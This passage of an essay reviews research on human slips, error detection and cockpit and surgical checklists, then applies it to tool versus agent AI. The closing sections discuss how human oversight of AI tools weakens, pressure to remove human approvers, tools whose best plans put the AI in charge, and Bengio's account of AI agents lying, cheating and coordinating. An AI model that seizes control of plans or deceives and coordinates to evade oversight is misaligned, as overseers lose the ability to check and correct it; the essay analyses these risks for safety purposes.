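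The students also hesitated very little, taking about 0.3 seconds longer than usual to respond after the longer interruptions and no longer than usual after the shorter ones. In most earlier studies people resumed much more slowly but made no more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the richer displays in many of those studies let people spend time working out where they had been. That supports premise 2 up to a point, since slowing down seems to prevent errors when people can find the missing information by looking for it.

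### Forgetting the last step

Someone who takes money from a cash machine may walk away without their bank card, because they already have what they came for. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, attribute this to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They built a computer model that skipped the final step when its working memory was heavily loaded, then looked for the same pattern in people.

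Their task was a game about destroying enemy ships, as Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) describe in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*. Players switched on a tracker before firing and had to switch it off once the ship was destroyed. Players with a large working memory and no other task forgot to switch it off about 15 per cent of the time. Players with a smaller working memory who also had to recall letters forgot about 75 per cent of the time. The two groups differed in both memory and workload, so the extra task cannot account for the whole gap.

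Li and colleagues studied whether the timing of an interruption matters. Thirty-five students operated a simulated doughnut machine and had to clean it at the end of each order. On some orders, a 75-second arithmetic task interrupted them. They forgot the cleaning significantly more often when the interruption came just before that step than when it came anywhere else. Li and colleagues explain that after an earlier interruption, a person still performs the second-to-last step, which prompts the last one.

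Chung and Byrne found that a cue appearing just before the final step eliminated the error in the tracker game, while a static cue shown earlier made no reliable difference. Byrne and Davis tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining, none of which did measurably better than practice alone. A redesign that forced players to switch off the tracker before they could finish did work.

People don't always like such cues, and designers can't always add them. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008) therefore built a system that follows a user's eye movements and gives a cue only when the user is very likely to forget the final step. In this line of work, well-timed prompts and design changes helped, but trying to make people more careful achieved little.

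### Corrections without deliberation

People also correct some errors too quickly to be relying on a slow, deliberate check. Rabbitt (1966) gave people tasks in which they made a series of choices from four or ten possible responses. They corrected errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. If they had waited for an outside signal, they would have needed to perceive it and then choose a response, which should have taken at least as long as an ordinary choice. They must therefore have detected the errors themselves.

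Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser, in *Are errors detected before they occur?*, summarise this research as showing that people classifying things under high time pressure almost always recognise their occasional errors and can correct them within a few hundred milliseconds.

A likely explanation is that people sometimes respond before they have finished processing what they saw. The processing then produces the right answer a moment later and triggers a second response. Recordings of brain activity fit this account, since signs of the correction appear before, or at least alongside, the electrical signal that normally follows an error. In later experiments, people also signalled their errors faster and more accurately by making the response they should have made than by pressing a single key used for all errors. This suggests that they knew the right answer and not only that they had made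 an error, although pressing the single key was also less practised.

Fast correction is a problem for any simple version of premise 2, because something other than slow thought catches the error. But it works only if the person is already forming the right answer, so it might have helped the physician who misplaced the decimal point but not the one who used the wrong formula. Because it comes after the error, it also helps only where the first response can still be undone.

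### When attention makes a skill worse

Attention can also cause errors. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues described two experiments on sport. In the first, experienced golfers putted while either listening for a particular tone or attending closely to their swing and saying "stop" as they finished it. They putted more accurately while listening for the tone.

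In the second experiment, footballers dribbled a ball through a line of cones while either listening for a particular word or reporting which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their stronger foot did better when listening for the word. Novices did better when attending to their feet, and so did experienced players using their weaker foot. Attending to their feet therefore hurt the experienced players' performance only when the movement was well practised.

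The usual explanation is that a skilled player runs a whole movement as one unit, and attending to the parts breaks it up again. Norman and Shallice also thought that deliberate control makes practised movements less smooth. But the players in these experiments were attending to how they moved, not checking whether they had the right target. The experiments are good evidence against constantly supervising a skilled movement, but they provide much less evidence about brief checks that the whole action is still the intended one, such as a driver might make at a junction.

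### Doctors who slow down

Diagnosis is a fairer test of deliberation because it depends on judgement rather than smooth movement. Many writers on medical error have blamed hasty, intuitive thinking and advised doctors to slow down. The medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman (not the Donald Norman who collected slips) tested this advice with colleagues including Sandra Monteiro and Jonathan Sherbino.

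*The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, published in 2014, tested 204 doctors in training at Canadian medical schools on 20 written cases. One group was told to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The reflective group took longer, but both groups diagnosed about 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Wrong diagnoses also tended to take longer than correct ones, presumably because doctors spend more time on cases they don't recognise.

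Monteiro and colleagues extended the work in 2015. *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* found that neither interruptions nor instructions to hurry significantly affected accuracy, and that experienced emergency physicians were faster and more accurate than trainees. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, trainees diagnosed cases quickly and then reviewed them. They changed few diagnoses, and their overall accuracy hardly improved.

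A second look can correct an error only if the doctor knows something the first look left out, and it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor gets 45 of 100 cases right. Of the 55 errors, 50 involve diseases the doctor doesn't know well enough to recognise and 5 are oversights. If the second look corrects 4 of the oversights but spoils 2 correct diagnoses, the doctor gets 47 right. If 40 of the errors had been oversights, correcting the same proportion and spoiling the same 2 diagnoses would have given 75. The second look is equally good in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from what the doctor already knows.

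Reflection has produced better results when researchers gave it more structure. In 2010 Sílvia Mamede and colleagues had 36 trainee doctors consider cases of certain diseases, then showed them similar-looking cases of other diseases. The second-year trainees tended to repeat a diagnosis from the earlier cases. Their accuracy improved when they went back over the case and listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. These trainees probably knew the right disease but were drawn to a more familiar one. Their errors are therefore closer to "yolk" than to the junior doctor's ignorance about kidney disease.

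In a 2017 review, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues concluded that teaching doctors to recognise their biases does not reduce errors, while exercises that help them reorganise what they know bring small but consistent gains. This does not undermine premise 2 as it applies to slips, since most of the diagnostic errors in these studies were probably mistakes rather than slips. But it is a reason not to assume that a wrong answer given quickly would have been right if given slowly.

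### Whether there are two kinds of processing

All these experiments use the distinction between automatic and controlled processing, which some psychologists think is too neat. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that theories with two types of processing group together features that need not occur together. In these theories, one type is unintentional, efficient, uncontrollable and unconscious, and the other is the opposite in every respect. Four features that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, but a strict two-type theory predicts that almost all mental processes fall into two of them. Melnikoff and Bargh said that nobody had shown this, and that many ordinary activities mix the features.

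Skilled typing has features of both automatic and controlled action. It is fast and takes little effort, so it seems automatic, but typists also type the words they want and can stop when they like. The fast error corrections that Rabbitt studied are mixed too, since they serve the person's goal, as controlled actions should, but are as fast as habits.

Even results from Schneider and Shiffrin's search task, the source of much of the distinction between automatic and controlled processing, do not always fit it neatly. In two later experiments, people searched as easily among many characters as among few without long practice, provided that the targets stayed consistent within the session. Low effort therefore does not always require long training. Shiffrin and Schneider themselves mention findings that people have some control over consistently practised search, and concede that "automatic"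 is a "possibly slightly inaccurate" word for it.

Defenders of two-process theories reply that the features don't all have to occur together. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already narrowed their theory in 2013. They defined Type 1 processing as running by itself once triggered and needing no working memory. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it lets a person think through a hypothetical situation without confusing it with the real one. Speed, lack of awareness and proneness to bias often go with Type 1, but they aren't part of the definition, and a quick answer can be correct. In 2018 Gordon Pennycook, Evans, Stanovich and others replied directly that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a version of the theory that its leading supporters no longer held.

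The reply answers much of the objection, but it means that a process's speed is no longer enough to infer that it is also unconscious and hard to stop, as it was under the strict version. Under the narrower version, each of these has to be shown separately. This matters for premise 3 because a machine that answers quickly may resemble a human habit only in its speed.

### Errors that harm nobody

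The experimenters could vary one thing at a time, so they have better evidence than Reason or Norman about what causes a slip and what prevents it. But their error rates don't carry over to hospitals or cockpits. Altmann and colleagues, for instance, asked any student who scored above 90 per cent in a block of trials to go faster, and a supervisor shouldn't do that to a nurse. Several of the other tasks also put people under heavy time pressure. An interruption is likely to make a nurse lose her place too, but we can't infer how often from the UNRAVEL task.

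People might also be more careful when an error would hurt someone. Praise and reports of poor performance did little to help the players who forgot the tracker, but forgetting it put no one in danger. Norman and Shallice say that danger is one of the things that call for supervisory attention, and a task without danger cannot test that claim.

These tasks also did not require participants to notice harm. The experimenters had decided in advance what counted as an error, and in the search and procedural tasks they had also told the participants. A student in the UNRAVEL task had only to remember which step came next, whereas the Welsh bus driver needed to notice a danger that nobody had told him to look for.

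An experiment on noticing such dangers would give people a routine that reaches its stated goal but would injure someone in a few cases, and would vary how much time and attention they had. Researchers can't let the injuries happen, so they would have to use simulations or written cases, as they do when they test language models with and without reasoning. The diagnosis studies come closest, since a wrong diagnosis could injure a real patient. But those doctors knew that each case was a test of their diagnosis, whereas the nurse who picked up the co-codamol had no reason to think that dose needed checking.

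## Checklists in cockpits and operating theatres

A checklist provides a cue when memory fails to, and it prompts people to compare a written item with the actual state of a switch or a patient. They are supposed to use it every time, so it can catch omissions nobody suspects.

A pilot who has forgotten the flaps will still find "flaps" on the checklist. But the checklist can't help with anything its designers left off, and it helps with the items it lists only if the pilots read them and look to check each one.

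### How pilots use a checklist

In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) studied the checklists that airline pilots use on every flight. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports.

They describe two main methods. With a do-list, one pilot reads out an item and the other sets the control and announces its new position, rather like two people following a recipe. With challenge and response, the pilots first set the controls from memory and then use the checklist to confirm the most important ones:

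1. One pilot reads out an item, such as "flaps". This is the challenge.
2. Both pilots look at the control and its indicator.
3. The other pilot states the setting, such as "fifteen". This is the response.
4. After the last item, the pilot who is reading announces that the checklist is complete.

In challenge and response, the crew set each item and two people check it later. A do-list also involves two people but has no separate check, so if an interruption makes the crew skip an item, they may never come back to it. Most airlines favour challenge and response or a mixture of the two methods.

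Airlines disagree about how much a checklist should include. Between starting the engines and taking off in a Boeing 757, pilots at one airline had to check 50 items and pilots at another only 13. A long list guards against more omissions, but pilots on short routes may have to go through it ten times a day. One airline's DC-9 checklists had 81 items for this stage of the flight, and its pilots told Degani and Wiener they were worried about poor checklist discipline.

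A short checklist leaves some items unchecked. In one incident, mechanics working on an airliner in Chicago left its three engine start levers in the wrong position. The crew then used the shorter checklist for intermediate stops, which did not include those levers. They discovered the error during the start, when an engine's readings were much higher than normal.

Pilots can also lose their place, because a paper card doesn't show which items they have completed. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants of 10 errors per 1,000 items when a checklist has no means of ticking items off, and three per 1,000 when it does. Some pilots keep their place by sliding a thumb down the card. One airline makes its crews start again from the top after an interruption, which is practical only if the checklist is short.

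In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The wing tanks were empty, and the pumps were not delivering the plentiful fuel in the centre tank. During take-off a knob had come off the autopilot and distracted both pilots, and the captain had called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer decided to do part of the list and then wait. While doing so, he had to retract the flaps and answer a radio call. He later wrote that he might have left the centre pumps off. The crew switched on all the pumps as part of the emergency checklist, the engines restarted at 12,200 feet, and the aircraft landed safely in Las Vegas.

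### Sixty flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes how crews used checklists on 60 normal flights at three airlines. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and recorded every deviation from the airline's written procedures that he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. Accident and incident reports can't show this routine use because they describe checklists that failed.

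| Kind of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and each other | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

Dismukes and Berman estimate that fifteen deviations per flight amounts to well under 1 per cent of the opportunities for one. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. Many of the deviations were also minor. The most common was failing to call out in time that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, a call that busy pilots may sometimes have had good reasons to put off. On the 31 flights whose consequences they analysed, 89 per cent of deviations had no visible effect, and about 9 per cent left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as flying at the wrong speed.

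The checklist deviations are the most relevant here. In 48 cases, pilots used the checklist to set the controls without first setting them from memory, which turned two checks into one. In 42, they left out an item or did it incompletely. They started a checklist at a bad time in 31 cases, recited it from memory in 17 and failed to call for it in 13.

In the remaining 43 cases, a pilot responded without properly looking. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article on the same study, describes a captain who answered "Closed" to the challenge "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. The first officer noticed that the rear cargo door was open. Another captain was looking straight at the switch for an air supply when he answered "On", but it was off. Berman and Dismukes think he may have seen what he expected to see, which they call looking without seeing.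 They can't be sure, because Berman could tell only which way a pilot's head was turned.

One airline flew several versions of the Boeing 737, and in a few of them the first officer had to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after starting the engines. On one of these aircraft, the first officer left the step out. This may have been a capture error, in which he followed the routine for the more common version. The pilots then went through two checklists that both covered the relevant panel, and did not notice the omission.

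In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways 737 left Cyprus with the pressurisation system set to manual. They had missed the setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed.

Crews were much better at correcting errors in operating the aircraft than errors in checking it. They corrected 32 of 62 errors in setting up a system, but only one of 113 omissions of a required cross-check. A wrongly set system often has a visible effect, but a missed cross-check usually has none because the setting is nearly always right anyway. Pilots therefore get little feedback when their checking gets worse.

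Rank seems to have mattered too. When monitoring, captains corrected 28 per cent of first officers' deviations, while first officers corrected only 12 per cent of captains'. Berman could not tell whether the first officers had missed the deviations or had noticed them and kept quiet.

The overall figure of 18 per cent is lower than in earlier research. Observers on other airline flights had reported that crews caught 36 per cent of errors, and crews in a simulator study caught 63 per cent. Dismukes and Berman suggest that their figure is lower partly because Berman also recorded trivial deviations, which a sensible colleague might let pass. They did not try to separate slips from deliberate shortcuts, and with only one observer they could not test how reliable the counts were. The study is therefore better evidence of how checking fails than of how often pilots make or catch slips.

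### Three take-offs without flaps

Flaps and slats are panels on the rear and front edges of a wing that extend to give more lift at low speed. Pilots set them before almost every take-off, and checklists prompt pilots to confirm the setting. In three well-known accidents, experienced crews tried to take off without extending them.

In August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 did not go through the taxi checklist at Detroit, which would have prompted them to check the flaps. In *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the aircraft would have passed 500 feet above the light pole it hit if just the slats had been extended. According to the NTSB, the crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. The only survivor from the aircraft was a four-year-old child.

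The crew missed the cue they needed to begin the checklist. Northwest pilots usually went through it within a minute or two of starting to taxi, but this crew first had to deal with new weather and runway information. Degani and Wiener explain that by the time the crew had finished, the aircraft had passed the part of the airport that normally reminded pilots to start the checklist. The pilots who landed without clearance had missed a cue in much the same way.

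A year later, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed on take-off at Dallas-Fort Worth. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that fourteen people died and that the pilots had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes shortly beforehand. This crew did go through the checklist. The flight engineer read out "flaps", and the first officer gave the reply that meant the flaps and slats were properly set. Investigators timed the exchange on the cockpit recording and found that he answered in less than a second, which left him little time to look.

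The Madrid accident of August 2008 provides the most detail. It is the subject of CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the report of Spain's air accident commission. The Spanair crew had already taxied out once that day with the flaps correctly set at 11 degrees. They returned to the stand because a temperature probe was overheating, and mechanics disconnected its heater. The crew then began their preparations again, hot and well behind schedule. They had four opportunities to get the flaps right:

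1. The first officer should have moved the flap lever after the engines started. He was probably used to doing this when the captain asked for it, and the captain did not ask.
2. The flaps were the last item on the next checklist. Just before the first officer reached it, the captain told him to request permission to taxi.
3. The crew should have reviewed the flaps in a briefing during the taxi. They left the briefing out, possibly because they had held one on the first taxi.
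4. On the runway, the first officer read out the final items and twice said "eleven". The flaps were at zero. The captain should have been checking his answers but was lining up the aircraft and had to look outside.

The aircraft was in the air for about ten seconds, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

CIAIAC concluded that the display was highly unlikely to have shown 11 degrees, because separate sensors on the two wings would have had to send the same wrong figure. Its explanation is expectation bias, the tendency to see what one is used to seeing. The first officer was also preoccupied with the automatic throttle. He worried that it would not work and mentioned this five times, the last time just before take-off. He was paying attention to a real technical matter, but this did not lead him to look at the flaps.

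All three aircraft had a warning system that should have sounded when the pilots tried to take off without flaps, but it failed each time. Accidents make such systems look worse than they are, because when the warning works, the crew abandons the take-off and there is no accident to investigate. Dismukes and Berman mention numerous confidential reports from pilots who abandoned a take-off after the warning sounded.

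The same caution applies to checklists, because most cases in which a checklist reminded a crew to set the flaps go unrecorded, and we don't know how many there were. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators had attributed mainly to the crew. In five, the crew had forgotten a critical task and the checklist had not caught the omission. These accidents show that a checklist can fail when it is most needed, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them.

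### Checks that share an expectation

Several checks, such as the four in Madrid, are much better than one only if no single cause can make them all fail.

In a hypothetical example, a crew omits one action in 100 and a check catches 90 per cent of omissions, so one omission per 1,000 actions gets through. But if the checker expects the control to be set, as the person who forgot it did, the check might catch only 40 per cent, and six omissions per 1,000 actions would get through.

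Adding another check widens the gap. Suppose the 40 per cent arises because in four cases out of nine the person really looks and catches 90 per cent of the omissions, while in the other five they see what they expect and catch nothing. A second check with the same blind spot lowers the rate only from 6 to about 5.6 per 1,000, because nearly all the remaining omissions are ones nobody really looked for. If the two checks had been independent, the second would have reduced the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

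In Madrid, the two pilots had many of the same reasons to believe that the flaps were out. Both had seen them out on the first taxi and before every normal take-off, and both were in a hurry. Two pilots give the most protection when each looks for himself. Degani and Wiener found that in some cockpits the pilot reading the checklist never looked up from it, which left the whole check to the pilot answering.

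Air traffic controllers, who issue the instructions, are a more independent check. A warning system that measures the position of the flaps is independent in another way, because expectations don't affect its sensors. But the system can also fail, and pilots can't tell from silence alone whether it has failed or has detected no problem. Spanair's crews did not have to test theirs before every flight. Developers who add checks to AI agents face the same question of whether a check shares the blind spots of what it checks.

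Practice makes the problem worse. The challenge "flaps" comes before nearly every take-off, and the correct answer is nearly always the same. Consistent practice of this kind made detection automatic in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments. Most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said checklists often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song". Many had at some time looked at a wrongly set control, seen it as correctly set, and answered accordingly.

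Degani and Wiener saw some pilots handle the checklist card out of habit, without reading it. On several night flights, a pilot took out the card but did not turn on a light. Other pilots touched the card, left it in its slot, and recited the items from memory.

A check that has become automatic is subject to the same slips as the action it is meant to check. A checklist prompts a person to check an item, but the person must still be attentive enough to compare what the list says with what is there. Checklists therefore depend on attention, though premise 2 of the analogy lists the two as if they were separate remedies. A checklist does make attention easier, since looking briefly at one named switch takes much less effort than staying alert for anything that might be wrong.

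Several of the proposed improvements slow the check down or take the comparison away from the pilot. One pilot on Berman's flights pointed at each switch as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to it. Electronic checklists in some newer aircraft sense the position of certain controls and show which items the crew still has to set. Dismukes and Berman also suggest that during simulator training, instructors could secretly ask one pilot to make an error and see whether the other catches it. This would give pilots some of the feedback they rarely get on normal flights. Dismukes and Berman expect little from simply telling pilots to follow procedures.

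### Checklists in surgery

In hospitals, researchers can compare outcomes for large numbers of patients before and after a checklist is introduced, a comparison the cockpit studies lack. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the introduction of a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it.

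The rate of complications in hospital fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, or from about 56 deaths to about 32. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some other improvement over the same months could have caused the drop.

A much larger test came when Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a checklist. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after in 101 hospitals, which performed more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

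These figures are compatible with a modest benefit from the checklist, but not with a halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher.

Researchers from the Ontario and eight-hospital studies took opposite sides in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate in the medical journal *The BMJ*. David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the checklist was being hyped, and Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argued that it was not.

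Urbach and Dimick found it implausible that a short list could prevent half of all deaths after surgery. Modern hospitals already required most of the steps on it, and nobody had proved that any one of them reduced deaths by itself. They also pointed out that deaths after surgery had already been falling, which makes any before-and-after comparison look favourable.

Urbach and Dimick knew of one published randomised trial, which Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015. Different groups in two hospitals began using the checklist at different times, in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Complications fell, but deaths did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Urbach and Dimick had doubts even about the fall in complications, because the people involved knew who was using the checklist and the analysis left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied with it.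 Leaving them out can distort the result. If teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, for example, the remaining patients in the checklist group will be healthier to begin with.

The same objection applies to studies that compare patients by how fully the team completed the checklist. In a Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying that other patients had. The checklist may have protected them, or careful teams with stable patients may have been more likely to finish it.

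Haynes and Gawande replied that the Ontario study's three months were too short for a whole province to change how its surgical teams work. They also objected that the study included many minor procedures, such as eye operations, after which few patients die with or without a checklist.

Haynes and Gawande preferred the evidence from places that had introduced the checklist with more support. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. There was no such change among patients who did not have an operation, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation, though the programme included more than the checklist. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick noted that deaths had not fallen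 in the state as a whole, and hospitals that volunteer for and complete such a programme may well be better at improving in other ways. Haynes and Gawande did not dispute this, but argued that even motivated teams need a tool.

The two sides agreed on more than the title suggests. Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist because it improved teamwork and involved nurses more. Haynes and Gawande said its designers had meant it to strengthen communication. In South Carolina, the hospitals where staff reported the greatest improvements in teamwork also had the largest falls in deaths. In England, the health service required the checklist early on, with little support. Staff there nearly always filled in the form but only sometimes used the checklist properly, rather like the pilots who touched the card and left it in its slot.

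The Ontario result seems the best guide to what happens when a health system simply tells its hospitals to adopt a checklist, and the effect there was small at most. The results from Scotland and South Carolina make it plausible that a well-supported programme does more, but they don't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training that came with it.

These death rates don't measure how many slips the checklist caught. A team could catch many slips without changing the death rate, because most slips harm nobody. The checklist could also save lives in ways other than catching slips. Team members identify themselves before the operation, and a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to speak up later, when she sees the patient losing more blood than the surgeon has realised.

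## Where a tool AI fits in the model of human action

Premise 3 of the analogy compares a tool AI that does not deliberate to an automatic routine. A human routine belongs to a person who has an intention and can sometimes intervene by paying attention. A tool AI involves software, a user and a designer, and it isn't obvious which of these corresponds to which part of a person. There are at least three ways to match them, and each leads to different expectations about when harm won't be prevented.

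Suppose a doctor types a patient's details, including kidney disease, into an AI tool and asks what dose of an antibiotic to prescribe. The tool returns the normal dose, which is too high for this patient, and the doctor follows it.

### The user as supervising attention

One option is to treat the tool as the routine and the doctor as the attention that supervises it. On this view, the overdose happens because the doctor did not look closely enough. If so, the same tool should lead to more harm when its users are tired or interrupted, and a well-timed reminder to check the patient's kidney function should help.

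Karnofsky wanted people to use tools in roughly this way, reviewing a plan and its likely effects before carrying it out. In an argument reposted on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first. But he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone about its results, so the user could spot the problem and choose another option.

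If the tool shows only a dose, the doctor has to remember the patient's kidney disease unaided. A note that the dose assumes healthy kidneys would give the doctor a cue at the right moment.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered that explaining a plan to a user is itself a hard problem. If someone asks a chess computer why they must move a pawn, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even though no human could verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A user who approved that plan might be paying full attention. Any error would come from a lack of knowledge, making it closer to a mistake than to a slip.

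Telling the tool to produce understandable plans could cause other trouble. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells them they will certainly die of it soon, so they kill themselves, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* objects that this describes an agent, because a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. That seems a fair reply to the disease example, but it doesn't help with the protein, which the user can't check however the tool presents it.

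The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Similarly, airline crews almost never corrected a missed cross-check, since the setting was nearly always right.

A more reliable tool could therefore lead to more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gets 1 in 100 answers wrong and its users catch 90 per cent of the errors. One error per 1,000 answers then gets through. If a better tool gets only 1 in 500 answers wrong, but its users have relaxed and catch 40 per cent of the errors, 1.2 errors per 1,000 answers get through.

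### The tool as a person acting on habit

The tool could instead correspond to a whole person acting on habit with nobody supervising. It gives the normal dose because that dose is by far the most common in the text it learned from, much as the experienced nurse reached for the usual co-codamol. The doctor's alertness may still determine whether the patient is harmed, but it doesn't affect whether the tool gets the dose wrong.

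On this view, errors should cluster where an unusual case looks like a common one. The tool should also do better if someone asks it directly about kidney disease or makes it work through the patient's details before answering. Researchers can test both predictions on language models.

Healthy people are never entirely without supervision, so the closest human comparison may be the patients with frontal lobe damage, who stuck to an old rule but were also easy to distract. If the comparison holds, a model that answers at once should give the familiar answer when one is much more familiar than the rest, and should be swayed by irrelevant details when no answer stands out that way.

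Premise 3 depends on something like this mapping, because an error is habit-like only if a better answer was available. If nothing in the tool's training linked kidney disease to a lower dose, deliberation would help little, just as careful reflection did little for the Canadian trainee doctors.

### The tool as an instrument

A pocket calculator has no intention, so nothing it does can depart from one. Karnofsky thought that describing a tool as "wanting" something was a category error, and it would be equally odd to call a tool absent-minded. If the tool is only an instrument, people make all the errors. A doctor who types 5 instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a programmer whose formula ignores kidney function has made a mistake. The remedy is to find that person's error and fix the tool's design or the way people use it.

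This works well for a calculator because somebody wrote its formula, but a language model has no hand-written rule linking drugs to doses. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explains that developers first train such a model to imitate human text and then adjust it by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. The developers of the antibiotic tool may have wanted correct doses and tested thousands of them without seeing this answer. They can still be responsible for it, but that doesn't explain why the tool failed on this patient and not on others.

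Bengio writes that AI systems "seek" or "try" things, but says this is shorthand for a mechanism that makes their behaviour predictable and does not excuse developers. We can use the vocabulary of habit in the same way. It is useful if it helps us predict where a model goes wrong, even if the model has no intentions and its developers are to blame.

### Agency and deliberation

Whether a system acts for itself is independent of whether it deliberates. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) contrast a neural network that instantly proposes a chess move with a program that first searches through possible continuations. Both can work as tools, and agents can likewise either respond instantly or search first.

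| | Responds at once | Deliberates first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A neural network that suggests a chess move without searching ahead | A chess program that compares many lines of play and then displays the best move |
| Agent | A car's stability control, which brakes a wheel when it detects a skid | A software agent that forecasts the effects of a patch before installing it |

Either chess program would become an agent if someone let it play its own moves online, but the amount it searches would not change. Training can also separate the two properties. Bengio describes one kind of training that teaches a model to reason before answering, and another that teaches it to use software and complete tasks.

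The comparison with human slips is about the difference between responding at once and deliberating first, so it supports a conclusion about tools only if tools deliberate less than agents. By Karnofsky's definition they don't, because tools and agents do the same calculation. He also suspected that intelligence inherently involves considering several actions and scoring each one before carrying any out.

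Existing software doesn't show a clear pattern either. Some chatbots write a long reasoning trace before they answer a question. Yudkowsky points out that much ordinary software acts without asking anyone, including stability control and programs that trade shares within microseconds. Agents often work through long tasks, which gives them more chances to reconsider, but they don't necessarily use them.

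### The pressure towards agency

Gwern argues that agents will tend to replace tools, partly for economic reasons. If a human approver takes up half of a trading system's decision time, even infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed. Firms therefore have a strong reason to remove the approver. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily when its software malfunctioned. A firm of that kind could not keep many humans in the loop and stay profitable, so when something fails, its people may not understand it in time.

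Human supervisors, who fill the role of supervising attention, can also add errors of their own. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, the human partners once improved the play by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, the humans' errors increasingly decided games, including slips as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also gain by choosing which data to learn from and how much computation to spend on a problem. But some of these choices happen entirely inside the software. A system that spends longer on a hard question and then shows its answer to a person is still a tool in the sense used here, so this part of the argument is also a reason for developers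 to build more deliberate tools.

The pressure could even come from a tool's own advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the most effective plan for reaching a goal may be one that puts the AI in charge of carrying it out.

In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, LessWrong users revisited the dispute after 11 years. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* goes further, arguing that developers cannot keep their AIs docile tools just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness tends to make them behave more like agents.

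If Gwern is right, many systems will lose the human supervisor that Karnofsky relied on, but the resulting agents won't necessarily deliberate. Reasoning takes time too, so a firm that removes the human approver to save a second may also cut the software's reasoning. On a hard programming task, where reasoning improves the result, competition would favour more of it.

### Checking for harm without goals

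In Norman's theory, a monitor detects a slip by comparing an action with an intention. A system without goals could still check its output for harm, as Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would.

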